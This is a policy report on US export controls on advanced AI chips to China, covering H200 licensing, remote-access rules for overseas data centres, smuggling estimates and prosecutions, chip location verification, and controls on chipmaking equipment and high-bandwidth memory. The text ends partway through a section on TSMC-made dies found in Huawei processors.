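| In storage in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | AsiaOne |
| Nvidia sold, in the quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation | AsiaOne |
| Reached the mainland | About 10,000 H200s for each of several large internet companies | AsiaOne |

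BIS therefore licensed about a quarter of what companies asked for. The published total covers both Nvidia and AMD chips, but H200s probably make up most of it. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the 600,000 chips there should already have had licences. The number of licensed H200s would then be between 600,000 and 880,000.

Nvidia gave its sales in dollars, so the number of chips sold has to be estimated from their price. An eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in mainland China in autumn 2025, or roughly $35,000 per chip including the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy nearly 70,000 chips, or 96,000 at $25,000 each. The estimate is rough, but Nvidia had clearly not yet sold most of the chips in Hong Kong.

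Even fewer chips were delivered to the mainland. "Several" companies received 10,000 each, or a few tens of thousands in total, and an unknown but reportedly small number came through intermediaries. Nvidia includes Hong Kong in its China sales, which may explain why it sold more chips than seem to have crossed the border. On these figures, probably fewer than one in ten of the licensed chips had reached the mainland.

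On 17 November, Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive the week before, told investors that the company had stopped shipping even this small number of chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026) noted in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter. Washington had not withdrawn the licences, but with 600,000 chips already in storage, Nvidia had little reason to send more.

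The effect on market share is harder to measure. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. He was lobbying for looser controls and had good reason to put it starkly. The research firm IDC counted the AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025 and gave Nvidia a little over half and Huawei about a fifth. Nvidia's total included H20s delivered before the April requirement. Its share in 2026 was surely much lower, though the $2.4 billion of autumn sales means it wasn't zero.

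### The argument for selling

Lutnick's remark about addiction was a crude version of a serious argument. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA software. Moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting code, so developers tend to stay with Nvidia as long as they can buy its products. If they can't, they buy from Huawei, and their purchases fund its next chip. They also find the faults in Huawei's software and train engineers to use it. Nvidia's sales prevent some of this and give the company more money for research.

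Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that the controls have already done much of this damage. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with some corporate funding. He says Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology five years ago but now design products for Chinese hardware, because no company can build a billion-dollar business on a supplier that the next regulation might cut off. He accepts that the controls have delayed projects and forced Chinese firms to use worse technology, but he thinks the delay will not be worth it if it produces a stronger competitor.

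The argument also assumes that China could get similar compute without Nvidia, so that selling it chips adds little to its capabilities, and that no decisive advance in AI is close. A government that expected such an advance within two or three years would care much more about how much compute China has now than about which software Chinese engineers use in 2035.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) defends both. Superintelligence here means AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. The commentary concludes that "AI scaling seems to have hit a wall" and that the strictest controls have therefore lost their justification. It also cites GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, as proof that Chinese firms can build capable coding models entirely on Chinese chips.

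AI progress since February has been far too fast to call a plateau. This removes the commentary's main reason for thinking that there is plenty of time, though it doesn't establish that superintelligence is near or that whoever builds it first would keep a permanent lead. GLM-5 is also awkward evidence for the commentary, because if Chinese developers can already do without Nvidia, selling them H200s would add less to China's capabilities but would also preserve less of its dependence on Nvidia.

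The contribution to American research looks small. Nvidia's revenue from all customers was $57 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so $2.4 billion from China would be about 4% of the company's sales, or less if its total revenue has grown since. Sales at the scale companies applied for would matter much more, because 3.4 million chips at $25,000 each would bring in $85 billion.

### The argument for refusing

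Opponents of the sales think Chinese AI developers lack compute more than anything else. China has able engineers, plenty of electricity and money to invest, but it can't make enough good chips. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 adds to China's supply instead of replacing a Huawei chip. Each sale then gives a Chinese developer more capacity to train models without slowing the domestic chip industry that the sale was meant to undercut.

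The opponents' favourite evidence is a statement by DeepSeek's chief executive that the ban on chip shipments was his biggest problem. A letter to Lutnick on the Senate Banking Committee's website quotes him and argues that China wants H200s for military and cyber operations as well as commercial AI. An earlier letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) posted on 3 December, blamed the H20's return on Nvidia's lobbying.

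This case also depends on timing. Sullivan called Trump's decision "nuts" and said that China's leaders "can't believe their luck". He was more careful in a January 2026 Foreign Affairs article with Tal Feldman, where they wrote that much depends on whether AI accelerates toward superintelligence or levels off for a long period. If it accelerates, rivals would struggle to imitate the result quickly, and Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls on every layer of the supply chain as far as officials could enforce them. Their opponents at Brookings agree that much depends on this question and disagree mainly about which outcome is more likely.

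In April 2026, after a classified briefing from the CIA, the NSA and other agencies, two House committee chairmen said the controls had strengthened America's advantage (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Nobody outside the briefing can check the evidence, and one of the chairmen, Brian Mast, was already sponsoring a bill to restrict chip sales.

### What buyers and Beijing did

Server prices suggest that Chinese buyers were short of compute. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A worldwide memory shortage probably accounts for part of the increase, but companies would not pay such prices for a chip two generations old if Huawei could supply enough equivalent chips. The prices are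 therefore evidence against the claim that selling H200s adds little to what China could get anyway.

Chinese buyers also still wanted Nvidia's products, as supporters of the sales would predict. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices. These orders may not be filled, for instance if Beijing blocks the cards as it blocked others. But if slower chips are enough to keep developers using CUDA, the United States doesn't need to sell H200s for that purpose.

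Beijing's behaviour is the largest problem for the dependence argument. Chinese officials seem to believe the argument and have acted to prevent that dependence. They allowed some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tried to reserve inference for domestic suppliers. This gives Chinese developers some of the compute they lack while Huawei keeps its customers. Castro acknowledges that Chinese agencies and industry associations often oppose a return to American suppliers even when Washington allows it. His point about uncertainty also applies to licensed sales. Washington banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, so companies have little reason to build their business around a licence for the H200.

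The same behaviour poses a problem for those who would refuse every sale. If compute were so scarce and urgently needed that each chip mattered, leaving 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would be a remarkable mistake. Those chips have about as much total processing performance (TPP) as 170,000 of Nvidia's B300s. Chinese officials may expect decisive AI to be further off than Sullivan fears, or they may accept slower progress now in order to build a chip industry that Washington can't cut off. They could also be wrong. Their restraint shows how much they value the chips compared with independence, but it doesn't show what the chips could do.

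On balance, the evidence supports the opponents' claim that compute is scarce in China, and it gives little support to the hope that licences can restore Chinese dependence. It can't show how soon decisive AI might arrive. Unless BIS revokes the licences, Chinese officials could admit the several hundred thousand H200s in Hong Kong whenever they change their minds.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act on 4 December 2025, four days before Trump's announcement. It would require the Commerce Department to refuse all licences to export advanced AI chips to China for 30 months, according to TechCrunch's *Department of Commerce may approve Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. The bill has not become law; if it had, BIS could not have granted the 2026 licences.

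Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a different bill two weeks later. His AI OVERWATCH Act would make the administration notify Congress before selling such chips to adversaries, much as it must for large arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the draft covered any processor at least as capable as the H20. Tom's Hardware later wrote that the bill would let companies sell the H20 without a licence to buyers whom the US government had not blacklisted. Congress has never blocked an arms sale under the equivalent procedure, because the president can veto the resolution. A similar power over chips might therefore do more to publicise sales than to stop them.

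The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, Roll Call (2026) reported. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it. He endorsed a complaint on social media, quoted by ArcaMax, that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA". By March the committee had also advanced the Chip Security Act, which concerns safeguards against the diversion of exported chips. Committee approval is the last confirmed step for both bills.

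Mast has meanwhile used a power he already had. The 2018 export control law lets a committee chairman publish licensing information that BIS normally keeps confidential, and in November he used it to release the totals for 2026. Two days later, the Associated Press reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still saw no need for further restrictions on Nvidia's exports to China (*Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

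## Chips outside China: rented computing, diversion and smuggling

Few licensed H200s had reached mainland China by November 2026, but Chinese companies were using many other American chips. They rented some legally abroad and bought some from smugglers. Both routes often ran through Southeast Asia, where most buyers could import advanced chips without an American licence until November 2026.

### Why Chinese companies could rent what they couldn't buy

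US export law controls the movement of items. Shipping a chip or sending controlled software to China is an export. When a customer in Beijing logs in to a chip in Malaysia, only data and results travel. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity in this way, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from an American law firm. The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 didn't change that position, so a data centre could rent an H100 to a company that wasn't allowed to import one.

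Chinese firms noticed early that they could rent access to restricted chips. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties. Renting has since become a large business. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the largest Chinese internet companies to double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029 (Rogelberg 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*).

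Rogelberg also cites a December 2026 report in which the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, estimates that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres inside the United States. ByteDance accounts for most of that share, and the researchers expect it to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips there by the end of the year. If that is most of the 13%, Chinese companies rent the equivalent of roughly half a million such chips worldwide, or more than a million H100-equivalents. This figure is very rough, because the researchers' range for ByteDance alone is 10,000 to 200,000.

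Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. That is about right for a developer training a model, who can download the finished model and keep it. But the difference matters to the two governments, because the owner of rented chips can cut off a customer, while a smuggled chip stays in China for the rest of its working life. Renting also left Chinese developers dependent on American hardware even as Beijing tried to reduce their use of it at home. Huang called remote access "a feature of the last policy", with some justification.

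### The AI Diffusion Rule and the gap it left

The Biden administration tried to solve the problem by limiting how many chips most countries could have. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, then relaxed the requirement for some destinations. Companies in 18 allied countries could buy freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained almost completely shut out. Most other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, each got a quota of 790 million TPP for the three years to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s (at 15,832 TPP each).

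Small orders didn't count towards the quota, and large data-centre operators could apply for a special status. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two kinds. American and allied companies could get a single authorisation to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, while companies from the middle group could get authorisation for particular locations. BIS also controlled model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model, for the first time, but only for the most advanced models whose developers kept the weights private.

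The quotas would have limited how much compute Malaysia could rent to any customer, Chinese or not. Governments that considered themselves American partners objected to being put in the middle group, and chip companies objected to losing sales. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, which came 18 months later.

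The retreat accidentally created a second gap. When BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, it took the part of its November 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad that covered the fastest chips and moved it into a new worldwide requirement. After BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters began to ask whether the older one still applied to those chips. BIS answered on 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that it did.

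NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips Chinese subsidiaries abroad had received in the meantime. BIS let data centres keep using the chips they already had. The guidance covered only chips for Chinese-owned companies, so a Malaysian company could still buy chips and rent them to a Chinese one.

Many people in Washington doubted that BIS had the power to stop this. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' use of American technology over the internet (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). BIS based its November rule on the 2018 export control law instead.

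### The November 2026 rule on data centres

BIS got around the old opinions by controlling the chip and leaving the rental itself mostly alone. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute becomes significant above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP:

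12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 95 eight-chip servers. With Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of 36,000, a data centre reaches the limit at 333 chips. Like BIS's other fixed thresholds, the limit will allow fewer chips as chips improve.

The limit still allows substantial training runs. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. On 758 H800s, the same training would take about five months. Leading developers now use far more compute than that, so the rule would make it hard to train a frontier model in a single rented data centre without a licence, but would not restrict smaller projects.

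BIS anticipated several ways of staying under the limit on paper. Morrison Foerster describes the main ones:

- BIS adds up the compute of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system.
- The requirement follows the chip after the first sale. An operator who later turns to Chinese customers can need a licence even if it had no part in the original export.
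- Building an American chip into a foreign-made server doesn't free it from control, however small the American share of the server's value.

BIS exempts recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network or products in an online shop, if the operator meets reporting and due-diligence conditions. It says these systems don't pose the same threat. The exemption is valuable to companies like ByteDance, but its limits may be hard to enforce because many of the chips that rank videos can also train language models.

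Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That may not be enough time, given how slowly BIS had been handling applications.

The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because it requires a licence only when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad. A Chinese company can therefore still rent Blackwell chips in Virginia. Chinese companies probably use this route less because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home, as the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggested in May. Some of the compute they rent may also serve TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9%, rather than Chinese AI development. But it is strange to require a licence for a data centre in Malaysia and not for one in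 the United States that serves the same customer.

### Licences for five more countries

The other main change concerns where chips go, whoever uses them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". (BIS also tightened the checks that foundries make on chip designers from countries under a licence requirement.)

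Companies with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, are exempt in all five countries. In return, they must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the new rule sets no national quotas. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS says that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

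Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft report, told Fortune that smuggling networks would probably shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. If he is right, the list will keep growing, and BIS will move back toward the worldwide licensing system it had just rescinded.

### Objections to the rule

BIS's interim final rule took effect before anyone outside government could comment. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to object, four weeks before the deadline for existing data centres to get their licences. Morrison Foerster expects the main disputes to be over the 12,000,000 limit and the method of adding up linked sites. An operator with several sites may have to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which is expensive because operators save money by pooling machines.

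The firm also calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre deals involving Chinese customers "contestable". This seems the industry's best complaint. Companies signed long contracts relying on published opinions that the regulations didn't cover renting. If BIS now treats some of those deals as violations, companies will trust its guidance less, and the agency relies on companies to do most of the checking.

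Others object that the rule would hurt the countries that host the data centres. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that it would reduce demand for AI computing in existing and planned data centres across Southeast Asia, with Malaysia likely to suffer most. Malaysia was also considering its own law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips, according to the Korean-language report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (Park, 2026). American cloud companies have less reason to object, because they are exempt from the country licences that their local rivals need.

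Some American critics think controls on remote access will hurt innovation in the United States, an argument American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* makes about the earlier bills in Congress. The argument applies less to the November rule, which doesn't cover data centres in the United States. But rental income from Chinese customers helps pay for new data centres abroad, so American chipmakers could still lose some sales because of the rule.

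President Trump added to the uncertainty the day after the rule took effect by saying his administration was keeping data centres out of other countries "because China will take all of them". He promised "tremendous penalties" but gave no details and said he hadn't briefed his officials, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). BIS's rule, however, allows data centres in other countries, and the agency said in its press release that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology.

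Beijing called the controls "economic coercion". They cover more than they did in 2022, when BIS restricted what companies could ship to China. BIS now also restricts what Chinese companies can do in Malaysia with chips they don't own. But it exempted recommendation systems because it judged them harmless, and it lets small customers rent without a licence. These exceptions suggest that the US government is not trying to cut every tie in AI computing.

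### How many chips smugglers have moved

Diversion means that a chip exported to one customer ends up with another who couldn't have got it legally. Nobody keeps a register of such chips, so researchers have to infer the number from other evidence.

Isabel Juniewicz of the research group Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, according to the group's *Geopolitics of AI*. Her median was 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China. If the rest of China's compute is held constant, the smuggled share could range from under a fifth to over half.

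Even the low estimate is far more than the few tens of thousands of H200s that companies had received legally by November 2026. The median is similar to the number of H200s that BIS had licensed, but most of those were still in Hong Kong.

In September Juniewicz published a separate check based on customs records. When two countries trade, one's export records should roughly match the other's import records. For 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A smuggler would produce this gap by hiding the shipment from authorities in the exporting country, where American controls matter, and declaring it normally on arrival.

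The missing $3.2 billion is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. A Malaysian-made server that travels to China through Singapore could therefore create the same mismatch even if the shipment was legal. Assuming about $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $3.2 billion would buy around 90,000 chips, or one seventh of Epoch AI's median estimate. If that estimate is right, most of the smuggled chips must have come through other countries, or through Malaysia without appearing in either set of records.

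### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

Criminal cases give firmer evidence about particular shipments, though prosecutors' figures are allegations until a court accepts them. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up. Ministers valued the servers at about $390 million.

On 8 December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty. The same day, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

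A much larger case followed in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of a scheme to divert them to China. They did not charge Supermicro itself.

Together these cases involve about $3 billion of hardware, or fewer than 90,000 chips at the price used above. Either the authorities have found only a small part of the trade or Epoch AI's median estimate is too high. The first seems more likely, because investigations take years and many never lead to charges.

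The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in the region. Officials suspect it of diverting at least $7.5 billion worth of them to China, Fortune reported. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly ending up in China. The $12 billion is the value of what Megaspeed bought, and nobody has shown publicly how much of that was diverted.

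EconoTimes summarises a timeline published by the Justice and Commerce departments. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after identifying possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Senior Democrats on two House committees have asked whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. They gave Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, until 1 December to provide documents. The Justice Department did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials in its statement.

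Cases like this are difficult partly because renting and smuggling can look alike from outside. Until November 2026, a company in Singapore could buy thousands of chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them all to Chinese customers without breaking the rules on exports to China, but moving the chips to China would break those rules. Investigators therefore need to know where each chip is, and they usually find out by visiting the site.

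### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some way to verify the location of exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, lists three options in the draft: inspecting facilities, relying on companies' own declarations, or having the chip respond to a signal.

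The last of these, which people call a ping, uses the speed of light. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

Maximum distance in kilometres = 150 × delay in milliseconds

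If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. China's southern coast is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. Slow networks add delay, which can make a chip look further away than it is but never closer. The method can't tell one building from another, but it can show that a chip is still in Southeast Asia.

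Supporters argue that this would be much cheaper than sending inspectors and would reveal a missing chip within days. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's own representatives told him otherwise. He recalls their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, so this is one supporter's account of a private conversation. But the physics is simple and modern Nvidia chips already hold keys for proving their identity, so the claim that it is infeasible is hard to believe. Such a system is still untested on millions of chips whose owners may be trying to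 defeat it, and someone who extracted a chip's key could answer from anywhere.

A more serious drawback is that mandatory tracking could hurt sales. China's internet regulator cited American proposals for tracking chips when it summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20. A legal requirement would make that accusation easier to repeat, including to buyers in the Gulf or India who don't intend to smuggle anything. A chip that only answers pings needn't reveal what its owner is computing or let anyone switch it off, but customers would have to trust Nvidia and the US government on both points.

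Location checks would also not prevent renting, because a chip in Malaysia rented by a company in Beijing would correctly report its location as Malaysia. The Chip Security Act's checks on where a chip is therefore complement the November rule, which covers who uses it.

The bill now has a good chance of becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Two other bills go with it. One covers chipmaking equipment, and the other is a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. By 8 December the House's defence bill included all three, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days, according to *House defense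 bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

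## Controls on chipmaking equipment, memory and foundry services

The third bill in the defence package, the MATCH Act, would restrict the machines that make chips. A chip smuggled into China is useful for a few years, but a lithography machine can print new chips for decades if the factory can get parts. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that equipment controls therefore have a longer effect than chip controls, limiting what China can make for years rather than what it can have today.

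Chipmaking machines are also easier to track than chips. BIS licensed nearly 880,000 AI chips for China in 2026. ASML sold 327 lithography machines worldwide in 2025, 48 of them EUV and 279 DUV, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). An advanced machine is about the size of a bus and ASML's own engineers install it, so the company knows where nearly all of them are.

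However, equipment controls work slowly, because China keeps the machines it has already bought and a shortage of new ones takes years to cause a shortage of chips.

### The machines and their makers

To make each layer of a chip, a factory deposits a film on a silicon disc called a wafer, prints a pattern on the film, etches the pattern into it and inspects the result.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
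|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | SMEE |
| Etching | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC, NAURA |
| Deposition | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan), ASM International (Netherlands) | NAURA, Piotech |
| Inspection | KLA (US) | Skyverse |

Chinese firms are much stronger in some types of chipmaking equipment than in others. They supply 40% of the domestic market for etching and thin-film deposition equipment, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, though probably mostly for older processes. According to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, but China has nothing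 comparable in lithography.

ASML depends on other countries too. Zeiss in Germany makes its optics, and an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes its light sources. The American parts give the US government a legal basis for claiming jurisdiction over machines made in the Netherlands.

### How DUV machines can stand in for EUV

Optics sets a limit on how close together a machine can print two lines in one exposure:

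Smallest spacing = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to raise the aperture to 1.35. Their limit is therefore 2 × 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 71 nanometres (nm). For a standard EUV machine with an aperture of 0.33, it is about 20 nm. In practice factories manage roughly 80 nm with immersion DUV and 30 nm with EUV.

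The finest lines in a "7-nanometre" chip are about 40 nm apart. (The 7 is a trade name and doesn't measure anything on the chip.) An immersion machine can't print lines this close together in one exposure, but it can print every second line and then print the ones between them in a second exposure. The second set must be within a couple of nanometres of its correct position. Engineers call this alignment error "overlay".

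Another method needs fewer exposures. The factory prints a line, deposits a film on both sides of it and etches away the original, leaving two lines. This takes more deposition and etching, which is one reason governments control those tools as well as lithography.

TSMC made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 without EUV, so the approach works commercially, but it takes much more work. In the mid-2010s ASML told investors that a 7 nm chip would need 34 critical lithography steps with immersion machines alone and 9 with EUV. These figures are only illustrative, since ASML was trying to sell EUV machines at the time.

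Suppose that each step ruins a fixed share of the chips on a wafer. The share that survives is:

Yield = (1 − loss per step) ^ number of steps

| Loss per step | Yield after 9 EUV steps | Yield after 34 DUV steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 71% |
| 2% | 83% | 50% |

A loss of 2% at each of 34 steps ruins about half the chips. Large chips have the lowest yields because each one has more area where a fault can occur. If faults occur at random, a phone chip with an eighth of the area would have a yield of 92% after the same 34 steps. Designers of AI chips recover some of the loss by switching off a chip's faulty sections and selling it with the others working.

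The extra steps also take up machine time. An immersion machine exposes about 275 wafers an hour, enough for about 8 finished wafers at 34 steps each. An EUV machine exposes about 160 an hour, enough for nearly 18 finished wafers at 9 steps each. With a 2% yield loss at each step, the EUV machine produces about 3.6 times as many good chips per hour.

An EUV machine costs around three times as much as an immersion DUV machine. A chipmaker that can't buy EUV can make up much of the difference in output by buying more immersion machines, though it will waste more wafers and need more processing. This is why the debate in Washington has moved from EUV to DUV.

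### The equipment rules from 2019 to 2024

The Trump administration began pressing the Netherlands over EUV in 2018. The following year the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) from the Dutch technology news site IO+. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy freely.

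Rhodium Group's *Running Target*, written in September 2022, inferred that Washington wanted to freeze China's logic chips at 14 nm. It also noted that SMIC was reportedly already making chips below 10 nm with DUV machines.

BIS's October 2022 rules required a licence to supply American items to any factory in China that made logic chips at 14 or 16 nm or below, or with modern three-dimensional transistors. The same requirement covered factories making DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nm or below, or flash storage with 128 layers or more. The rules also barred Americans from servicing any of these factories without a licence.

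At first, these rules mostly bound American companies. The United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023, but neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government published an agreement. That July, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment. Its rule covers lithography, etching, deposition and inspection, and doesn't name China.

In September 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less, which covered ASML's newer models. BIS thought this too lenient, and in October it claimed authority over immersion machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nm if they were going to advanced Chinese factories, however little American content the machines had. The Dutch took over licensing for the older models a year later.

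The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made its last large change on 2 December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) and a companion rule. It added 24 types of equipment and three types of software to its controls, and put 140 organisations on the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to equipment from countries such as South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls.

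*The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes an exception that allows limited exports to less advanced factories under strict conditions. The exception fits derisking better than decoupling, because BIS was trying to separate China's advanced chipmaking from the rest of its chip industry.

### High-bandwidth memory

The December 2024 rule was also the first to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate product. Huawei's AI chips, like Nvidia's, need HBM, and nearly all of it came from South Korea and the United States. A Chinese designer might therefore get its processors made at SMIC but lack the HBM to go with them.

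BIS measures a stack of memory by its bandwidth density, and requires a licence above a density of 2:

Bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

HBM2E, the generation Huawei used in 2024, delivers about 460 GB/s from a stack of roughly 110 square millimetres, a bandwidth density of about 4.2 GB/s per square millimetre. BIS said every type of HBM then in production exceeded the limit. Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM in Korea with American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule applies to it.

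Chinese buyers anticipated the control. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* notes that companies had until 31 December to comply with some of the new requirements.

The rule also had a gap, because it didn't cover HBM already attached to a processor. Nvidia could keep selling the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of HBM, until BIS restricted that chip in April 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported the same month that traders were attaching HBM loosely to cheap chips so that buyers in China could remove it. China's capacity to make its own HBM matters more each year as the stockpile shrinks.

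### Chips that TSMC made for Huawei

Controls on equipment achieve little if a Chinese designer can get its chips made in Taiwan. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, but in October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC die.

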